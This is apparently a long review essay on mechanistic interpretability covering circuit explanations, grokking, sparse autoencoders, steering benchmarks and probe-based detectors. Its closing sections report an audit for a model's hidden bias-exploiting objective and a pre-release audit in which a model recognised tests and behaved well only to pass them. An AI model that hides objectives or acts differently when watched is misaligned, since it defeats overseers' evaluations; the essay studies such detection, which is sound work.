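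A random baseline would reveal the problem with the nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues. If the random copies also score 100%, the p-value is 1. But the baseline can't be used to choose among the 85 XOR circuits, because all of them fit the trained network perfectly.

The *Dead Salmons* paper traces this second problem to *overdetermination*, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. In the example with components A and B, a preference for simple explanations leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out B alone, which predicts an output of 0 when the model gives 1. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence when researchers cannot narrow them down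 to one.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking whether different methods find equivalent features, which may be easier to answer because it does not require knowing the true features. But probes and sparse autoencoders both look for directions, so they could agree because they share an assumption.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Science often accepts several explanations of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Explanations can also differ because they serve different purposes or leave out different details, but this is a weaker defence of the XOR circuits because Méloux and colleagues held both the purpose and the type of simplification fixed.

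In the philosophical paper *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some properties of an explanation, called *explanatory virtues*, make it more likely to be true. They say researchers should choose the explanation with more of these virtues when two fit equally well. They distinguish the virtues from properties that researchers happen to value in practice, such as apparent elegance.

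*Dead Salmons* partly accepts this approach but points out that virtues do not always decide between explanations. A and B are interchangeable, so they have the same virtues. The paper also argues that people who think a network implements one true algorithm still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, even if they are right that it exists.

Some conflicts between explanations disappear once we state the level of description. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, we can describe the network that adds three numbers in one step as computing (x + y) + z or x + (y + z), as long as we don't claim that either order is built into it.

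Other explanations conflict because they are stated too strongly. If parts A and B can each produce a model's output alone, "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true, but neither "A produces the output" nor "B produces the output" is a complete account. Someone predicting the model's normal output needs only one of the true statements, but someone removing a dangerous ability needs both, because B would still produce it if only A were ablated.

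## Do the parts people can read account for a network's performance?

A readable part found in a network that performs well may not be the reason it performs well. Crediting the part mixes two claims, that the network succeeds because it has learned concepts like ours and that the parts people can label account for most of its performance. Either claim can be true without the other. A network could rely on the concept of a wheel but spread it over thousands of neurons that nobody can label. It could also depend on a few parts that are easy to describe but match nothing a person would use for the task.

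### Human concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines the common argument that networks must have learned human concepts, because they now do tasks that only people could do before, and people use concepts to do those tasks. Many researchers add that networks store these concepts in single units.

The argument fails because a network can usually do a task in more than one way. To tell sweaters from shoes, it could use their shapes, which define the two classes, or other cues that people notice, such as shoelaces. It could also use fine textures that are typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accident of the dataset, such as the background colour.

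Freiesleben concludes from several kinds of evidence that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and guesses that the useful non-human ones are more numerous. Developers routinely adapt a trained network to a new task with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only accidents of the first dataset. Concept activation vectors show that some image classifiers are sensitive to human concepts. But noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, so classifiers must also use properties that people don't.

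He is more sceptical about single units. In his view, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the concept's contribution to the prediction. *Network Dissection* tested only the first condition, and even its best published examples overlapped with the labelled region by no more than 30%. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors for "airplane". When a follow-up study removed units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

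Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow from the small effects of removing units individually. Those effects show that no single unit is essential, but the group may still be important because its units may duplicate one another's work.

Language models give a clearer example of a neuron that meets only one of the two conditions. Arora and colleagues studied a task in which a model gives antonyms in various languages. One neuron's contribution perfectly separated Arabic from the other target languages, but they found no single neuron that controlled the output language by itself.

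Both conditions can hold for a structure that is larger than a neuron. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The network's activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve, and moving an activation along the curve moved the car in the predicted image. The network had learned and used the human concept of position without being given positions explicitly.

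### Learning about the world from a network

Scientists often want to understand the phenomenon a network predicts rather than the network. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that *link uncertainty* hinders this more than a lack of transparency does. Link uncertainty is a lack of outside evidence connecting what the model has learned to the phenomenon.

One of her examples is a network that detects skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network's success can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations. Another network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its accuracy may depend on grooming or on how people take pictures of themselves, so it doesn't explain anything about orientation without independent evidence of a biological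 connection, which a complete list of the network's neurons would not provide.

Scientists could still find, by looking inside, that the second network responds to glasses and camera angles, which would weaken the biological explanation. Internal analysis can help them choose which connection to investigate, although they need other evidence to establish it. Some philosophers reply that Sullivan's argument works only for a weak notion of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires understanding the network too.

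Sullivan later qualified the argument in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, where she argues that scientists need more transparency when mistakes have worse consequences. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, describes Sullivan as treating networks like scientific toy models, which show only how something could work until someone reduces the link uncertainty.

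### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition has no link uncertainty, because people already know the right answer to every question. It is also the task that gives the best support for the second claim, that readable parts account for most of a network's performance. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

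The network treats each number as an angle. If P is the number that the sums wrap around at, and k is a whole number called the frequency, it computes

```
w = 360° * k / P

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)*cos(wb) - sin(wa)*sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)*cos(wb) + cos(wa)*sin(wb)

score(c) = cos(w(a+b))*cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))*sin(wc)
         = cos(w(a+b-c))
```

The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of a and b, the attention and MLP layers combine them, and the output weights compare the result with every possible answer c. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, which happens when c is the correct answer.

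Take 2 + 4 with P = 5, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step is 72°, so 2 becomes 144° and 4 becomes 288°. The formulas give a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of 0.95 for the sum, which is the position of 1 on the circle. The scores for the five possible answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | -0.81 | -0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | -0.81 | 1 | -0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
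| Total | -0.5 | 2 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

The correct answer ranks first at each frequency alone, but adding the frequencies together widens its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. The wider lead matters much more for P = 113, where the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing parts of the network with values calculated from its formulas. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Projecting the MLP activations onto the ten directions for the sines and cosines of the five frequencies halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised the loss from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse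 than the 4.73 from assigning equal probabilities to all 113 answers.

The parts people can read therefore account for essentially all of this network's performance. The improvements are small in absolute terms, since the original loss was only 0.00000024, but they are good evidence that the unexplained remainder doesn't help the network perform. Freiesleben would have to count sines and cosines as human concepts, because he requires only that someone uses a concept and can communicate about it. But hardly anyone adds 2 and 4 with sines and cosines, so a mathematician can read this network's parts even though it doesn't add the way people do.

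### A circuit that forms before the test score rises

The same network memorised its training examples early on and answered them perfectly, but failed on new pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to follow how the network changed during training. The *restricted loss* measures how well the network does with only the five key frequencies in its output, so it falls as the circuit for addition forms. The *excluded loss* measures how well the network does on the training examples without those frequencies, so it is low when the network relies on memorised answers.

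| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit had formed well before the sudden improvement. Training included *weight decay*, a pressure towards smaller weights, and the circuit works with smaller weights than the memorised answers require. Weight decay therefore gradually removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit on new pairs. Without weight decay or a similar restriction, the networks did not grok.

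Someone who watched only the test score would have thought the network was learning nothing for thousands of epochs. Nobody could have calculated these two measures during training, however, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures generally have this weakness, and that grokking is where they have worked most completely. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the improvement would come.

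Barez and colleagues report that experiments have since confirmed two new effects predicted by a theory of the two competing circuits' relative efficiency. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general solution loses it after further training on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement is only partial.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A complete explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same task equally well. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained more networks on modular addition and found that small changes in the set-up led to different algorithms. Some networks used the method described above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others used a different method, the Pizza, and some ran several algorithms in parallel.

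The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages their positions instead of adding their angles. With P = 5, the midpoint for 2 and 4 is (-0.25, -0.18), at an angle of 216°. The midpoint for 0 and 1, which have the same sum after wrapping, is (0.65, 0.48), at an angle of 36°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

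When two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the lines are hard to tell apart, so the Pizza depends on other frequencies for those pairs. The Clock doesn't have this problem, but it has to multiply sines and cosines, which is harder for a network than taking an average.

A researcher who saw only the circular embeddings could easily misidentify a network's algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. Even if that is right, an engineer editing a particular network still needs to know which version it uses.

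### Selective neurons and accuracy

If readable neurons made networks perform well, networks with more of them should be more accurate. Researchers first tested this with *class selectivity*, which compares a neuron's average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others:

```
selectivity = (favourite - others) / (favourite + others)
```

A neuron whose activation averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. One that is active only for dogs has a selectivity of 1.

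Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated growing numbers of units in image networks. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy after fewer units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among networks trained on the same true labels, those that did worse on new images also depended more on single directions. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the network's performance.

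These are correlations, so in *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity directly by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised it. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of one network on small photographs by more than two percentage points. In another network, they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks they tested. Freiesleben reports a later result that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in the images, whereas higher selectivity could help against certain deliberate attacks.

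The experiments are strong evidence that a good classifier does not need neurons that favour one class, such as dogs. They are weaker evidence about readable neurons in general, because a neuron can be readable without favouring any class. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, respond to curves in dogs, cars and cups, so a training term that penalises class selectivity would not suppress them.

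Studies disagree about whether neurons with a single meaning, as distinct from neurons that respond most to one class, go with better performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that one group found that reducing the number of single-meaning neurons improves a model's performance, while another found that models with more of them are more capable.

### Readability in larger models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. People saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 answers, neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. None of the newer networks had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, which was nearly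 ten years old.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata claims the opposite for language models, writing that "bigger models learn narrower neurons" in a passage thezvi quotes. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he gives small models as one reason earlier researchers found confusing neurons.

The two results don't strictly conflict. Zimmermann and colleagues compared image networks that differed in design and training as well as size, and they tested whether people can predict a unit's responses, not whether the unit has one main job. But the earlier result does show that better networks don't always have more readable units.

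Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, offer a way to reconcile them. They ran the same inputs through pairs of separately trained models and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match. They call these *Rosetta neurons*. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion, their number grew as

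```
number of Rosetta neurons = c * (number of neurons)^α,   with α between about 0.5 and 0.7
```

With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the network falls by 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches and did not show this trend.

As the models grew, the Rosetta neurons became more selective, while the others stayed weakly selective or became less so. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron almost to themselves, and the rest share the remaining neurons. If so, the average neuron could become harder to read even as the clearest ones become easier to read. Suppose Rosetta neurons make up 20% of a small model and 10% of a large one. If the share that people can read rises from 60% to 90% among Rosetta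 neurons and falls from 20% to 15% among the rest, the overall share drops from 28% to 22.5%.

This fits poorly with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Part of the gap may come from the measures used. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a neuron's output direction points to a few particular tokens. A neuron that acts mainly through later layers could have a clear job and still score near zero. For image models, GPT-5.4 judged each neuron by only its 20 most activating images, so weaker activations were not assessed.

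Dravid and colleagues used the activation of a single Rosetta neuron to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. GPT-2 learned JavaScript almost as well from this selection as from the correctly labelled functions. The neuron detects JavaScript very well, but the experiment doesn't show how much the model it came from relies on it.

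### What replacing activations costs

A direct test of how much of a network's performance its readable parts account for is to run the network on only the explained part of its activations. Counting readable neurons doesn't measure this. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then replaced the real activations at one layer with its reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

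Earlier work had usually compared the loss with the reconstruction to the loss when the activations are set to zero, which can make a reconstruction look far better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The reconstruction recovers 97.5% of the difference between 10 and 2. But a model trained with much less compute may also reach a loss of 2.2, because language models improve slowly with more training.

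A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power can still do many of the same things, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability. But the figure overstates how much of the model's performance the explanation accounts for. It covers only one layer, and replacing every layer would probably do more damage. It also includes all 16 million features, whether or not anyone could say what they respond to, so the share of performance that depends on well-understood features must be smaller.

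*DUNE* (2026) avoids this loss by splitting a neuron with several meanings into subunits that add up to the original neuron. If a neuron computes 2a + 3b - c, for example, one subunit could compute 2a and the other 3b - c. The method groups the inputs that activate a neuron by which incoming connections contribute, then divides the weights accordingly. The paper tests it on image models and on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B.

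Because the subunits add up exactly, the network performs as before. An arbitrary division of the weights would also preserve performance, so the unchanged performance is not evidence that the split is meaningful. That evidence has to come from separate tests of whether each subunit responds to one thing.

### Paying for readable circuits

If readable parts are hard to find in ordinary networks, developers could train networks that have more of them. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers to predict Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 999 in 1,000 weights were zero.

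For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model's performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. In that circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

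At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the whole model larger allowed it to be both more capable and easier to read. But the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

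Some of that inefficiency comes from the hardware, since AI processors are designed for matrices full of non-zero numbers. A different restriction might also reduce the inefficiency. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier work, describes a change to the nonlinear function in MLP layers that raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35% to 60% without lowering performance. But the change may have made other features harder to find. Nobody has yet shown that Rudin's claim about accuracy holds for language models large enough to be useful.

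### The fractured representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) propose that ordinary training may make networks harder to read than they need to be. They compared pairs of small networks that compute the colour at each position in an image. Both networks in a pair draw the same picture, such as a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked best and the software produced variations of them. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture.

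The two networks produced nearly identical pictures in different ways. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it computes one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because unrelated aspects of the picture affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it limits how well these models generalise and keep learning.

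The comparison with the Picbreeder networks shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee equally readable parts. Extending this finding to large models is much more speculative. The trained network had to reproduce one picture, so nothing rewarded it for learning that a mouth can open. A language model is trained on many sentences about mouths, and a shared representation would help it predict them. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, in which people kept choosing images that could change in interesting ways.

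The modular-addition network is another reason for doubt, because gradient descent with weight decay first produced memorised answers and then replaced them with a single tidy mechanism. However, some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained ran several algorithms side by side, a mild form of fracture, and still gave the right answers. A proper test of the hypothesis would compare two language models that predict text equally well but differ in how fractured they are, to see whether the less fractured one does better on problems unlike its training data.

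## What have these explanations been used for, and did they help?

An explanation that covers only part of a network can still be useful, for example to find a fault or detect a dangerous request. Whether it helped depends on how it compares with the simplest alternative that does the same job, such as rewriting a prompt, training an ordinary probe or reading through the training data.

### The horse classifier and the aeroplane borders

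Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use his name for models that solve a task with an unintended cue.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a model with layer-wise relevance propagation. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on horses. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the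 horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly lowered the older model's "horse" score but barely changed the deep network's. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also had a fault. It accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders of other images, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing it strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps.

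High accuracy on the benchmark had not revealed either fault. The heatmaps did help, though it is less clear that they had to come from inside the model. A model-agnostic method that covers up parts of a picture might have highlighted the same corner, and the test that confirmed the fault only required editing photographs. In another of their examples, a network playing a pinball video game scored endlessly by nudging the table and ignored the flippers. The heatmaps prompted the researchers to look at those games, but anyone watching the network play could have seen this.

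How much a heatmap helps also depends on the person reading it. The tag was easy to notice because it was far from the horse. In Kim and colleagues' test with captioned pictures, people who saw saliency maps did little better than guessing.

### Faults in the data

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can expose similar problems in a dataset. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to train a detector for harmful requests, using a collection of harmful prompts and a collection of harmless ones. One of the SAE features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. The researchers then removed this and other formatting differences.

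Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar problem in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE feature that separated the two fairly well was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary linear classifier, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so they could have found the problem without an SAE.

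They also examined CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The linear classifier also exposed labelling errors, but on sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than the classifier did. This is an advantage for the SAE if the vote was right, but language models also make mistakes about grammar.

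### Editing facts

If we know where a network stores a fact, we should be able to change it there. Meng and colleagues tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as a landmark's name, so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored activations from the run without noise, a form of activation patching. Restoring the activations of middle MLP layers at the subject's last token was particularly effective at recovering the answer. Changing the weights of one such layer could make the model give a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

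*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layer where restoring activations had the largest effect was not the best guide to where an edit would work. This casts doubt on the earlier result, which had seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the fact was stored.

The toy network shows how this can happen. For the input (3, 1), h1 contributes 8 to the output and h2 contributes -2. To change the output from 6 to 7, someone can halve the output weight of h2, which gives 8 - 1 = 7. The edit works even though h1 contributes most of the output. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the answer came from that layer.

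### Steering compared with prompting

People can change a model's behaviour by steering it with a direction in its activations, or simply by telling it what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

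```
score = 3 / ( 1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency )
```

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't get a high overall score by making the model just repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

The benchmark also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. The measure is the AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

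| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

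Prompting steered best, and SAE features were far behind. Choosing the feature with labelled examples made SAEs good detectors, but only about as good as a classifier that counts words, and they steered no better than before. The linear probe was an excellent detector but steered much worse than the difference of means, as we would expect from the earlier three-neuron example.

The SAEs did poorly partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the features' automatically written labels, and they acknowledge that these labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature will produce the wrong concept.

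Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels for SAE features. They matched the features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on online forum posts, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

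This comparison favors the SAEs because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while the SAEs were used to steer towards a selected set of new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

With the better labels, steering scored nearly as well as prompting on whether the concept appears. The features therefore mostly had the effects their labels described, which is good evidence for the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They point out that prompting has a built-in advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

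### Removing what a classifier should not use

Some researchers use these explanations to stop a model from using certain information. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. They used SAE features to remove this reliance without any examples labelled by gender.

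The usual fix is to collect examples in which gender and profession aren't correlated, so a method that works without them would be valuable. But deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concludes that the task was easier than he had expected, and he is less confident that the method will work on harder tasks. He still thinks it could help where nobody can collect the right examples and the unwanted information isn't tied to particular words.

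### Detecting harmful requests

A company that runs an assistant may want to detect harmful requests. Smith and colleagues chose this task to test SAEs because it is practical and can be described without mentioning interpretability. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to rely less on coincidental patterns in the training data, and so to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests included *jailbreaks*, text meant to trick a model into complying, and the jailbreaks in the test set differed from those in the training set. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

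An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE lost some of the relevant information.

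The SAEs had also helped clean the data, as with the question marks, which benefited the linear probe too. Without this cleaning, the probe might have learned to rely on the punctuation and done worse. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the problem another way with more time.

### More than a hundred other detection tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets because any single task might happen to suit linear probes. One task, for example, was to predict whether a headline ran on the front page. They looked for conditions that should favour SAEs: very few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

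The main comparisons measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improves test results for someone who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on a separate validation set. An extra option can make the result worse. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.88 on the test. The person picks the SAE probe, and their test score is 0.02 lower than it would have been with the ordinary one.

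When data was plentiful and balanced, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs also brought no meaningful average improvement when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. A validation set would be misleading when labels were wrong or test data was unfamiliar, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe did worse on average.

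A feature for the phrase "living room" detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was right for English, but it would have been wrong to read the label as the general concept.

The study also shows how a weak comparison can make a method look good. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes used only the last token. When the researchers added a simple probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, which shows that much of the apparent advantage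 had come from giving the SAE probes more text.

Marks objects that such experiments don't test whether SAEs find the right features. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because a small set of clear concepts may not be the best basis for classification. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they are now less sure that an ideal SAE should do better. A member of their team replied to Marks that the size of the performance gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, and that several other failures had contributed to the team's pessimism.

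Both points are reasonable. The results are strong evidence against using current SAEs when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence about what researchers can find with them when they don't know in advance what to look for.

### Looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested that second use. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the bias-exploiting model that researchers later used to test natural language autoencoders. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed.

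The successful teams had another advantage over the fourth besides access to the weights, so their results don't show that they succeeded because of that access. Marks says that *semantic search*, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact words, later proved a good alternative to SAEs in this exercise. The experiments with natural language autoencoders support this, since an agent that could search the pretraining text gained nothing from the autoencoders.

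This limits the value of internal methods more for a developer, who can search the training data, than for an outside auditor, who has only the weights. But such a search works only if the data contains recognisable traces of the problem.

### Testing a model that recognises tests

An audit before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of internal methods adding something that ordinary tests did not. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and behaved well to pass.

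When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose from 0% to roughly 8%, so the company could no longer take the original figure at face value.

The rate in ordinary use may differ from the 8%. Steering may not have fully removed the model's awareness of the test, and it can also damage behaviour in other ways. Google DeepMind names these side effects as a core difficulty, since researchers have to show that the change in behaviour comes instead from the model no longer recognising the test.

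Writing more realistic tests is the obvious alternative, but DeepMind's researchers expect this to become very difficult as models improve. The method that worked best simply used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

### Learning from a network

People may be able to learn from a network that outperforms them. Schut and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that represented ideas uncommon in human play, and used them to choose positions that illustrated each idea. Four grandmasters studied these positions with AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions of the same kind.

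This is a demanding test, because the explanation had to improve the play of people who were already experts. But with only four participants, it is hard to tell how much they gained from the concepts and how much from practising on positions that AlphaZero had solved. AlphaZero's strength also provides an independent standard for judging moves, which is often missing in science.

Engineers can also use what they learn to build better networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. It also mentions an attribution method from 2013 that helped its inventors find a record-setting image classifier. However, engineers also make many improvements by trial and error and might have reached the same designs that way.

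### Practical tasks or complete explanations

In 2025 Google DeepMind's team deprioritized SAE research, then largely gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Nanda explained the change in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now starts from a problem in AI safety, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries simple methods such as prompting and probing before more complicated ones.

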